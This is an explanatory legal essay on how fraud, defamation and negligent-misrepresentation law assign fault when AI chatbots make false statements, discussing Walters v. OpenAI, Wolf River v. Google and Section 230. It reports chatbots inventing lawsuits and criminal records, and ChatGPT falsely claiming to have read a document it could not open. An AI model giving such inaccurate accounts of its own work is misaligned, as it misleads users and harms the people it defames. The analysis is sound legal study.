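# Knowledge, recklessness and intent in fraud, defamation and misrepresentation law when an AI model makes the false statement

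## The mental states the law asks for and whose they could be

Fraud, defamation and misrepresentation are civil claims over false statements. Someone who loses money by trusting a lie can sue for fraud, which English lawyers call deceit. Someone who loses money by trusting a careless statement can sometimes sue for negligent misrepresentation, and someone whose reputation suffers from a falsehood told to others can sue for defamation. Falsity alone is seldom enough. The claimant usually also has to prove the state of mind of whoever made the statement, by showing that they knew it was false, had no belief in its truth, or at least took too little care.

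Courts developed these rules for human speakers and for companies that speak through human employees. A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can generate a statement for a stranger that a named man is a convicted criminal, even though nobody at the company that built the model wrote the statement, read it or thought about the man. People have been suing over such outputs since 2023, and judges have to decide whose state of mind counts and what evidence could prove it.

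### From no fault to intent

The mental states can be roughly ranked, as a used-car sale illustrates. A dealer tells a buyer that a hatchback has never been in a crash, when it has.

The lowest level is liability without fault, where the dealer's state of mind makes no difference. If the false statement is a term of the contract, the dealer has broken the contract even though he checked every record and a previous owner had forged them.

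Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. The dealer believes what he says, but he has not opened the service folder on the passenger seat, which a careful dealer would have done. His sincerity does not help him, because the court measures his conduct against an objective standard.

Recklessness depends on what the dealer himself thinks. Suppose he notices that one door is a slightly different red, suspects a repair, and still says the car has "never been in a crash". American defamation law and the English law of deceit define recklessness slightly differently. In American defamation law, it means publishing despite serious doubts about the truth. In English deceit, it means making a statement without caring whether it is true, which also covers a dealer who knows nothing about the car's history, has no particular suspicion, and makes the claim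 because it sells cars. The difference could matter a good deal for machine-written text, because it may be hard to find anyone who doubted a sentence but easy to find people who had no view of it.

The dealer has knowledge if he has read the repair invoice. Courts also treat willful blindness as knowledge, so he still counts as knowing if he leaves the envelope sealed because he is nearly sure what is in it.

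The highest mental state is intent, where the dealer knows the statement is false and makes it to get the buyer to sign. Intent concerns what a speaker is trying to bring about, while knowledge, recklessness and negligence concern the truth of what he says, so a speaker can have knowledge without intent. If the dealer tells the same lie to a friend in a pub to show off, he knows it is false but is not trying to sell anything. An eavesdropper who bought the car relying on the lie would have a weak claim for fraud.

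### Deceit and negligent misrepresentation

The leading English case on deceit is the House of Lords' 1889 decision in *Derry v Peek*. A tramway company's prospectus told investors that the company had the right to run its trams by steam. It needed the consent of the Board of Trade, which the directors took for a formality. The Board refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares in reliance on the prospectus, sued the directors and lost. Lord Herschell held that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, or without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true or false. He treated recklessness as a form of lack of belief, since a person who does not care whether a statement is true can have no real belief in it. An honest belief, however foolish, therefore defeats the claim. A court may infer from very weak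 grounds that the speaker never held the belief, but weak grounds are only evidence of that.

The claim now has five parts: (1) the defendant made a false statement, (2) the defendant knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, which lawyers call scienter, (3) the defendant meant the claimant to rely on it, (4) the claimant did rely on it, and (5) the claimant lost by doing so. American courts use much the same list. Under § 526 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, a misrepresentation is also fraudulent if its maker lacks the confidence in it that he states or implies, or knows that he lacks the basis he claims for it. A chatbot's answer that cites a nonexistent court document implies a basis that does not exist. But the test depends on the maker's confidence and knowledge, so a court must first decide who the maker is.

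For decades after *Derry v Peek*, English law gave no claim to a person who lost money by trusting a merely careless statement, unless they had a contract or some special relationship with the speaker, such as that of client and solicitor. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* extended liability in 1963. An advertising agency had asked whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank replied that the client was good for its ordinary business. The agency lost about £17,000 when the client became insolvent. The House of Lords held that someone who takes on responsibility for a statement owes a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it. The agency's claim still failed because the bank had given its reference expressly "without responsibility", a long-established device that developers also use when they print a warning under every chatbot answer.

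The American version, § 552 of the *Restatement*, covers a person who supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions, and who does so in the course of business or in a transaction in which he has a financial interest. If he failed to use reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information, he is liable for the money they lose by justifiably relying on it. The claimant does not have to prove that the supplier doubted the information. But only a person, or a member of a limited group, whom the supplier meant to guide or knew that the recipient meant to guide can sue. A dealership whose website answers questions about its own cars fits this description fairly well. The developer of a general chatbot fits it less easily, because the chatbot answers anybody about anything.

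### Defamation and the American exception

Defamation at common law originally required no proof of fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones misbehaving in Dieppe. A real barrister of that name sued and won, though the paper said it had made up the name and had never heard of him. English law still does not require the claimant to prove fault, and leaves it to the publisher to raise a defence.

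American law was similar until 1964. A claimant in the United States must now prove fault. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists the elements of a claim as publication to a third party, a false statement of fact about the claimant, the required degree of fault, and harm to reputation. The degree of fault required depends on who the claimant is.

*New York Times Company v. Sullivan*, a U.S. Supreme Court case, changed this. The newspaper had run a full-page advertisement, bought by civil rights campaigners, that contained several errors about police conduct in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, won $500,000 from an Alabama jury, but the Court threw out the award. It held that under the First Amendment a public official cannot recover damages for a falsehood about his official conduct unless he proves "actual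 malice", which it defined as "knowledge that it was false" or "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not", rather than as spite. Three years later the Court extended the rule to public figures, such as celebrities and prominent activists.

In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's own files held news stories that contradicted the advertisement, and nobody had checked them. The Court held that having those stories on file did not amount to knowledge that the advertisement was false. Sullivan had to prove that the people at the newspaper responsible for publishing the advertisement had the required state of mind. That is still the rule. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, an activist's suit over chatbot statements, a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), explained that a claimant must ultimately prove actual malice in the responsible individuals and not in the organisation as such. By the same reasoning,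 a developer does not know that an output is false merely because the truth was somewhere in the model's training text.

The Court explained "reckless disregard" in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office, read out on television a union member's sworn statement that money had passed between a union boss and a deputy sheriff named Thompson. St. Amant had not checked the statement. According to Kirtley's (2009) encyclopedia article on the case, the Court held that a failure to investigate does not in itself establish bad faith, and that the claimant must show that the defendant actually "entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication". Justice Fortas dissented, arguing that St. Amant had a duty to try to verify the charge. The test is subjective, but a publisher cannot win simply by swearing that he believed the story. The majority said a jury may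 disbelieve him if, for example, he invented the story, based it wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call, or published something so improbable that only a reckless person would have circulated it. A chatbot's invented criminal record looks a lot like the first example, but the claimant has a problem because invention is evidence of the inventor's state of mind, and no employee invented the record.

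Public figures also face a heavier burden of proof. In most American civil cases the claimant has to show only that a fact is more likely than not. Public figures must show actual malice by "clear and convincing proof", as Justice Stevens wrote for the Court in a later case. That is considerably stricter than the usual civil standard, though still well short of the criminal one. In *Sullivan* the evidence lacked the "convincing clarity" that the Court demanded.

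Private claimants have less to prove. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man shot dead by a policeman, and a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society called him a Leninist and wrongly implied that he had a criminal record. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court declined to make him prove actual malice. It let each state choose its own standard for private claimants as long as the state required some fault, and most states chose negligence. A private claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but presumed damages (which a jury may award without proof of harm) and punitive damages require actual malice, at least where the statement concerns a matter of public interest. The developer's position therefore depends on whether a chatbot makes the same false statement about a senator or a plumber.

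### How a model states a falsehood that nobody wrote

A language model's developer trains it on a vast body of text, adjusting billions of numbers until the model becomes good at predicting the next fragment of a passage. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The finished sentence may be one that no person has written. The likely continuation tends to be true where training has given the model good information on a subject, but where it has not, the model still produces plausible text, such as a realistic case name or a docket number in the correct format. Engineers use the term "hallucination" for fluent, false output that the model's sources do not support.

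An AI model can make a false statement from accurate material. In a suit that Quinn Emanuel describes, Microsoft's Bing search engine summarised the career of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and then continued with the word "However" and the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Each part was true of one of the men, but together they falsely implied that the educator was the terrorist, and no person had combined them. The court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so it did not rule on fault. A model can also make false statements when it is given web pages to work from. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that the AI summary at the top of Google's search results reported a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. There was no such lawsuit, and according to the complaint the sources cited beside the statement did not support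 it. The company says that customers cancelled contracts.

A system trained to predict text might well carry internal information about which sentences are true, since that information helps prediction, and researchers can test whether a given model does. Quinn Emanuel think it implausible that a "probabilistic language model" could know whether its next word is true, let alone entertain serious doubts about it. They may be right, but their conclusion does not follow from the fact that the model predicts text probabilistically.

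### Four candidates for the guilty mind

Suppose the dealership moves its sales online and licenses a chatbot built on another company's model. A customer asks about the red hatchback, and the chatbot answers that the car has never been in a crash. One could look for a state of mind in the model, in the developer that trained it, in the deployer that offers it to customers (here the dealership), or in the user who typed the question.

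Of the four, only the model helped word the answer. It is also the only one that cannot be sued, because it is not a legal person. For its internal states to count, a court would have to attribute them to a company, as it attributes an employee's knowledge to an employer. Courts have so far been reluctant to treat software as an actor. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled under the federal hacking statute that a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer. Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, observed that the hard part is working out which person. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Delaware officials had proposed a new legal structure in July that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms. The legal person would then be the firm, and a claimant would still have to identify a source for the firm's knowledge.

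The developer's staff measure how often the model errs and on what sort of question, but they almost never know that it is about to tell a particular customer something false about a particular hatchback. The American defamation cases have mostly depended on whether general knowledge of error is enough for fault, and whether a complaint about a specific output makes a difference.

The dealership has the opposite problem. Its mechanics may know that the car was in a crash, but they did not know that anyone was saying otherwise. Under a rule like the bring-home requirement, a claimant cannot simply combine the mechanics' knowledge with the statement on the website. Negligence is much easier to argue, since the dealership chose the tool and could have tested it.

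Some judges do not accept a company's use of software as an excuse for not knowing. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), investors who had lost money in a stock scam sued Meta for, among other things, aiding and abetting the fraud in advertisements it had carried. Judge Richard Seeborg thought that even a cursory look at the advertisements would have aroused suspicion. Meta replied that no one had looked, because its review was automated. He found that answer "confounding" because the company had chosen to screen with software and could not now claim ignorance as a result. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, objects that the judge either assumed that a machine can know something or treated delegating a task to a machine as willful blindness, without arguing for either. Goldman is right that these are separate theories. Meta is liable under the first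 for what its program detected or should have detected, and under the second for having arranged not to find out. A company that automates a job because no human staff could get through the volume has a decent answer to the second.

The mental state could also be the user's. A user who only reads a falsehood has defamed nobody, but one who repeats it is a publisher like any other. The law firm Haynes Boone gives the example of a newspaper reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player, gets the arrest record of another player with the same name, and prints it unchecked. The player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. Of the three, the reporter has the most familiar kind of fault, since he read the sentence, could have checked it and chose to publish. Quinn Emanuel notes that such a claimant will have the prompts, the outputs and whatever the user did next, all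 recorded at the time. This is unusually good evidence of what someone was thinking.

### Section 230 and text that a company's own model composes

In the United States a defendant may be able to avoid the question of fault. U.S. Congress' *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) provides that no provider of an "interactive computer service" shall count as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the man but not Facebook. The protection covers only information from "another" provider, and the Act defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company whose own model composes a sentence looks very much like one. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the statute as a congressman, described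 its principle in *Section 230 Retrospective* (2022) as making content creators liable for the illegal content they create. According to Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Cox agrees that the statute would not protect chatbots.

The best counterargument is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* anticipates this "remix" defence and argues that it should fail where the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The article was written by a lawyer for the claimant in the Google case, but its argument seems right for pure inventions. It fits less well where a chatbot accurately repeats a libel from somebody's blog.

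Judge Seeborg drew a similar line in March 2026, in two rulings on the same day about the same type of scam. The investors in *Bouck* alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used generative AI to write some of the false text. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, writing that the scammers supplied the inspiration but the language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta* the claimants complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by the scammers, and there Section 230 barred the claim. In June the judge dismissed the *Bouck* suit under a federal statute that bars many state-law claims over securities fraud. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's own false statements to investors. Claimants in other fields face a similar difficulty, because to get round Section 230 they must say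 that the text is the company's own, and they must then prove that the company was at fault for it.

As of early December 2026, no appellate court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, calls the question "an issue of first impression" and notes that even *Bouck* left the degree of Meta's contribution as a question of fact. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reported in March on a suit by three teenagers over sexual images made with xAI's Grok chatbot. That suit may force a decision. Defamation defendants have shown little interest in raising Section 230. Google's motion to dismiss the Starbuck case rested on damages, publication and actual malice, and Haynes Boone's account of OpenAI's motion in an earlier Georgia case does not mention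 Section 230 either.

The Section 230 defence has also lost some of its value for ending a case early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the ruling for making lawsuits longer and more expensive. A developer that loses the argument early may now have to go through discovery, when each side hands over its documents, before a higher court considers the point. Those documents include engineers' emails and complaint logs, where a claimant would look for proof of what anyone at the company knew.

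## Walters v. OpenAI and whether knowing that a model errs is fault

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. In June 2023 he sued OpenAI because its chatbot, ChatGPT, had described him as the defendant in an embezzlement suit that did not exist. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes his claim as the first of its kind against an AI developer. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, gave summary judgment for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, meaning she found nothing for a jury to decide. Part of her reasoning depends on the unusual circumstances of the one person who read the statement. The rest concerns all developers, since they all know that their models sometimes invent things.

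### What the journalist asked and what he believed

The reader was Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group. He had been friends with Walters for more than ten years. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint.

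OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the chat logs to reconstruct what Riehl did next. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new session, pasted in only the complaint's web address, and asked for a list of the accusations. One second later ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. Riehl entered the address again, and ChatGPT produced an apology, a statement that it had reviewed the document, and a summary of a suit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he asked once more whether it could read the file, ChatGPT answered yes and produced a summary that named Mark Walters as the defendant.

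Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had sued him for embezzlement. ChatGPT nevertheless supplied the paragraph about him and then the full text of the fictitious complaint. It also supplied a case number, which Riehl found belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He telephoned Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him the story was "completely made up". By then about ninety minutes had passed. Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts but could not reproduce the error. This is unsurprising because ChatGPT picks each piece of text from a range of possible continuations.

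The two sides disagreed about what Riehl had believed in the meantime. OpenAI pointed to his deposition (his sworn pretrial testimony), in which he called parts of the output "nonsensical" and said he knew very well that Walters did not manage the foundation's money. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted the same deposition to argue the opposite, because Riehl had also called the statements "very convincing" and said that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". OpenAI replied in a footnote that Riehl had briefly wondered whether ChatGPT had found some other, confidential lawsuit, and that no reasonable user would have thought it had.

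On summary judgment, a judge must read the evidence in favour of the party opposing it, and testimony that a man suspected his friend of fraud would often be enough to send the point to a jury. But Quinn Emanuel notes that the test Judge Cason applied allows the reader "time for reflection", so Riehl's hour and a half of suspicion mattered less than the conclusion he then reached.

### Warnings and the reasonable reader

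Georgia law treats a statement as defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts about the claimant. Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have read ChatGPT's output that way. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the ruling, lists her reasons. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms of use and other notices warned that output could be inaccurate. Riehl had also received "flat-out fictional" answers from ChatGPT before, and he admitted that he knew this output was false from his knowledge of the real lawsuit and his own research.

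Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes the judge as saying that this ground "alone is sufficient" for summary judgment. Her rulings on fault are therefore alternative reasons for a result she had already reached. They also come from a county trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Judges elsewhere may still find her reasoning useful because there is so little other authority on the question.

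Walters had argued that a warning label does not by itself rule out liability. He cited a Georgia decision, *Smith v. Stewart*, under which an author who calls a book a novel can still be liable if readers would reasonably recognise a real person and take what the book says about her as fact. He said OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public as a research tool, which people consult to learn facts. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the claim hopeless, but wrote of the judge's approach that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this whole class of lawsuit is moot.

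The ruling need not go that far, because Riehl received two kinds of warning. ChatGPT told him that it could not open the link to the document he was asking about, which gave him a reason to distrust any summary that followed. The notice under the text box, that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", appeared whether an answer was true or false. Such a generic notice gives the reader no reason to doubt one answer more than another. It also becomes less convincing as models improve. If 999 answers out of 1,000 are true, a sensible person who reads the notice will still believe the answer, and the developer would want him to.

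AEI defends the ruling because it encourages journalists to check what a chatbot tells them and developers to warn people. Expecting journalists to check is reasonable, since that is part of their job, but it is less obvious that a homeowner comparing two builders should verify a chatbot's account of each before believing it.

The judge also held that Walters had no damages to recover. Walters had testified that he was not claiming to have been harmed, and he had sent friends text messages celebrating the "massive" publicity. He asked for presumed damages because the output accused him of a crime, but the judge held that his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, because Georgia requires a claimant to ask for a correction first and he had not. He argued that asking would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and nobody could say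 what it would mean for a chatbot to retract in one session what it had generated in another. The argument failed, but its second point raises a real problem for retraction statutes, which legislators wrote with newspapers in mind.

### Why the negligence argument failed

In a Georgia defamation case, negligence depends on what a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would have done, given the skill and experience normal in its profession. OpenAI cited Georgia authority that the profession largely sets this standard and that the proof normally comes from an expert. Walters offered no expert. He asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI denied it in a separate section of its brief.

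OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, reported that all the major language models can hallucinate and that OpenAI had worked extensively to reduce the problem, partly by training its models on human feedback about their answers. He thought that predicting every error was nearly impossible and that checking each output for accuracy before the user saw it was not technically feasible. He said any attempt to do so would destroy the speed that makes the product useful. Nobody contradicted him, and the judge concluded that OpenAI had used reasonable care, citing its "industry-leading" efforts and its repeated warnings to users. Goldman suggests that future claimants who sue a company of this size over its main product rebut its experts.

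Walters' one argument about fault was that OpenAI had been negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all when it knew that the system would produce falsehoods. Judge Cason replied that "such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", and added that a developer would be liable for its model's mistakes however hard it worked to prevent them. A developer that cut its error rate from one statement in ten to one in a million would be liable for every remaining error, just like a developer that did nothing, because both would know that some errors remained. The judge's reply seems right as an answer to the rule that Walters proposed.

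Knowledge of an error rate can still be relevant to negligence. Suppose a manufacturer knows that one in 10,000 of its kettles will overheat, but not which ones. If a cheap fuse would prevent the resulting fires and the company leaves it out, the company is careless, in large part because it knows the rate. Walters could have made a similar argument. He would have needed to show how often ChatGPT made this type of error, identify a precaution that would have reduced such errors, and give some reason to think that a careful developer would have taken it. The court did not decide whether such an argument would succeed, because Walters never made it.

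Goldman has a different worry, about judging care by industry standards. OpenAI was so dominant that it more or less set those standards, so it would probably always meet them, while a smaller developer with less money might not. Outside defamation, American negligence law has long allowed courts to find that an industry's usual practice falls short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The Georgia cases OpenAI cited give more weight to the profession's standards, and a claimant there would need an expert willing to testify that the leading company could reasonably have done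 more.

### Knowing a rate and knowing an instance

Judge Cason also held that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning a person who has joined a public controversy and must prove actual malice when suing over statements connected with it. Walters reported an audience of 1.2 million for each quarter-hour of his programme. He objected that there was no controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one, and that a defendant may not turn someone into a public figure by starting the controversy. OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly, as the work of gun-rights organisations. The definition will matter in other hallucination cases, because nobody can have taken part in an invented scandal, but under the broad definition a well-known campaigner will usually have to prove actual malice when a chatbot invents one within his field.

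Walters had failed to prove negligence, so he could hardly prove actual malice, which is harder to prove. According to AEI's account of the order, the judge nevertheless explained that Walters had not shown that any employee had a "way of knowing" that ChatGPT's answer to Riehl was likely to be false. OpenAI's awareness that ChatGPT might make mistakes was not enough, because the awareness had to concern "the specific challenged output itself". OpenAI had made a similar argument in an earlier motion, which said the company had no knowledge of Walters or of the statements and cited a federal appeals case, *Turner v. Wells*, as requiring malice about the particular statements in dispute.

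A developer can be almost certain that its chatbot will make some false statements and still have good reason to believe that a statement picked at random is true. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 million statements about people in a month, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. The developer should expect about 10,000 false statements. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 100 (the square root of 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), so the total will almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300. But an engineer asked about one of the 10 million statements, picked at random, should be 99.9% confident that it is true.

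Philosophers call a similar puzzle the preface paradox. A historian who has checked every sentence in her book can reasonably believe each one and still apologise in the preface for the errors that must remain. American defamation law applies the fault test to the individual statement. A Georgia claimant has to show that the defendant was aware the statement was probably false, and a 0.1% probability of falsehood is far too low.

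The example assumes that errors are spread evenly, which they seldom are. Suppose that most of the falsehoods come from one type of request:

| Type of statement | Statements | False | Chance that any one is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of documents the model could not open | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Everything else | 9,990,000 | 1,000 | about 0.01% |
| All statements | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

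The overall rate is the same as before. But an employee who had seen the first row would know that a summary of an unopened document was probably false, even without reading the summary or having heard of the person in it. Riehl's question falls in that row. These figures are invented. Neither side's brief gave a real error rate, either for ChatGPT in general or for requests like his. If the people responsible for the product had read results like these from an internal test and left the feature on, a claimant would have had a serious argument that someone did have a "way of knowing" that the output would probably be false.

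### Whether serious doubts can be about a system

The test in *St. Amant* is whether the defendant had serious doubts about the truth of his publication. Walters wanted to apply that test to ChatGPT as a whole. In his brief, he compared OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". OpenAI constantly warned users that the answers might be wrong, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in public that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth did. Walters treated the warnings as an admission of doubt, but the judge wrote that they "negate any possibility that a jury could find OpenAI acted with actual malice", according to *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations*, a news report on the ruling.

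Neither reading is quite satisfactory. A warning shows some concern for the reader, but people who warn others about a statement may well doubt it themselves, so it is hard to see why warnings should rule out actual malice altogether. The comparison with the gossip fails because the gossip doubts a particular story, whereas OpenAI's notice expressed mild doubt about all of the model's output.

Walters had a better reply to the bring-home requirement, the rule that a company's actual malice must exist in the people responsible for the publication. *Sullivan* concerned a newspaper, where people handled every item before it was printed. OpenAI said that human review of ChatGPT's output was not feasible. Walters argued that the company was in effect claiming that nobody could sue it because it had built a machine that produced lies without human help. His argument has some force. A developer's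 staff make decisions only about the system as a whole, so if their doubts about the system can never count, a public figure will have almost no way to prove actual malice over the first appearance of a false output. (The position is different once the company has been told that a specific output is false.) OpenAI came close to accepting this, saying in a footnote that Walters was "highly unlikely" ever to meet the standard because the statements were a computer's output.

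*St. Amant* itself offers some support for looking beyond the particular sentence. The Court said a jury may find recklessness where the publisher had obvious reasons to doubt an informant's truthfulness or the accuracy of his reports. An editor who prints a tip from a man he knows makes things up cannot defend himself by saying he had no view on that tip, because his doubt about the source extends to what the source tells him.

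The main objection to treating general knowledge of error as fault is that the same rule would apply to newspapers. A newspaper that runs a corrections column knows that tomorrow's edition will contain mistakes. If that knowledge counted as reckless disregard, every newspaper would have actual malice about every error, and *Sullivan*'s protection for honest mistakes would disappear. New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic raised a related concern in a brief supporting neither party. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that the clinic thought liability based only on awareness of a general risk would sharply limit companies' ability to offer these tools and raise serious First Amendment problems. The clinic equally opposed what it saw as OpenAI's attempt to win categorical immunity.

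The two positions can be partly reconciled by asking how reliable the source is for the type of statement in question. An editor has no reason to doubt the next report from an informant who is wrong once in a thousand reports, but does have reason if the informant is wrong nine times in ten. A developer's doubts about a system could likewise amount to serious doubts about an output if the developer knows that outputs of that type are mostly false. On this view, the newspaper is safe because almost everything it prints is true, and so is a developer that knows only of a low average error rate. The judge was right to find no actual malice on the evidence that Walters produced. But her phrase "the specific challenged output itself" would be too strict if later courts read it to require knowledge of the individual sentence.

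It is unclear how high the error rate in a category would have to be. Georgia's formula of probable falsity suggests more than half. Someone who thinks a statement has a one in three chance of being false might have "serious doubts" about it. A jury would also have to find the evidence clear and convincing. No court appears to have had to set a figure for machine-written text.

### What a reasonable design might be

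Negligence does not require anyone to have doubted that the statement was true, so disputes with private claimants are more likely to be about how the developer engineered the model. The NYU clinic suggested borrowing a test from product liability, which would require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a decision the developer could have made that would have prevented the output. The clinic thought this would let courts hold some developers liable without punishing developers merely for knowing that models err.

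*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), by the computer scientists Peter Henderson and Tatsunori Hashimoto and the law professor Mark Lemley, had taken a similar approach. The article examined defamation alongside other liability for dangerous output and found that the legal answer often depends on technical details of how a system produces its text. The three saw many obstacles to holding developers liable but opposed blanket immunity, and they urged courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. The technical details matter here because "reasonable design" means little until someone names a feature. A system can produce the same false sentence by copying a passage from a source, paraphrasing it or answering from memory, and the available precautions are different in each case.

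Riehl's session shows how specific the argument could be. The version of ChatGPT he used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection, so the software around the model could have recognised a request to summarise a web page and refused it every time. Users would have lost very little, since a summary of a page that the system has not read is worthless. ChatGPT did refuse at first, but it invented a summary when Riehl entered the address again, so OpenAI had achieved the right behaviour but had not made it reliable. An expert for Walters could have tested how often repeating a request overcame the refusal, and asked OpenAI's engineers whether they knew. White's evidence that no developer can prevent every error would not have answered those questions.

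Other precautions have greater drawbacks. A chatbot that refused all questions about whether a named person had been in legal trouble would never invent a conviction, but it would also withhold true and important information about politicians. A developer could allow such answers only when the system has found a source, or have a second model compare each accusation with the source before the user sees it. These checks would make answers slower and more expensive, and the second model would also make mistakes. The usual question in negligence is whether the harm avoided justifies such drawbacks.

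Judge Cason's finding of reasonable care concerns the product as OpenAI offered it in May 2023. A precaution that was experimental then may be routine by the time of a later output, and a developer that has not improved its precautions cannot rely on having once led the industry. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers the case worth revisiting a year later for both what it decided and what it left unresolved. The largest unresolved question is probably what reasonable care requires.

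### Wolf River Electric and a claimant with losses

The pending suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, could test this. According to the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), employees first saw the false AI summary, about a suit over deceptive sales practices, in September 2024. Further searches produced different versions. One dated the lawsuit to 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third mentioned consent judgments and more than $300,000 returned to consumers. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name.

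Google's first summary cited four web pages: the attorney general's April 2022 announcement of a suit against other solar businesses, a local news report about that suit, a newspaper article, and a customer's review. According to the complaint, the first two do not mention Wolf River, and the other two do not report a suit by the attorney general.

Wolf River's case against Google lacks several of the weaknesses in Walters' case. The false statement about Walters reached one sceptical friend and nobody could reproduce it, whereas Wolf River says that several searches produced variations on the same falsehood. The people who read them were members of the public without the real facts to hand. Quinn Emanuel points out that the cited sources also made the statements look reliable. Google can reply that the links gave readers a way to check, and that anyone who opened them would have found no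 such lawsuit. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable customer would open four links before believing a search result.

Wolf River also claims large losses, which it put at $24.7 million for 2024, and in June 2025 it estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, and that former customers told them they had pulled out after reading on Google about a settlement with the attorney general. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though the chief executive had assured him that the statements were false. The cancellations described in the complaint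 come to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the company will have to prove that Google's summaries caused the rest of the losses it claims.

Wolf River may also need to prove only negligence, since, as the Volokh Conspiracy notes, it does not appear to be a public figure. But in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star & Tribune* (1985), the Minnesota Supreme Court required corporate claimants to prove actual malice against media defendants when the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest in the area. Google could argue that the honesty of local solar installers is such a matter, especially since the attorney general had sued several. Wolf River could answer that a search company publishing its own model's text is not the kind of media defendant the court had in mind.

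If negligence is the standard, Wolf River will need the evidence that Walters never offered. The complaint points to an obvious better design, an automatic check on whether the cited pages support the accusation. Even a crude search for the company's name would have flagged the attorney general's announcement and the news report as not mentioning it. To catch a page that mentions Wolf River in some other connection, Google would need a program that compares the claim with the text. Experts could testify about how well such programs worked in 2024 and how much they would have slowed down a search.

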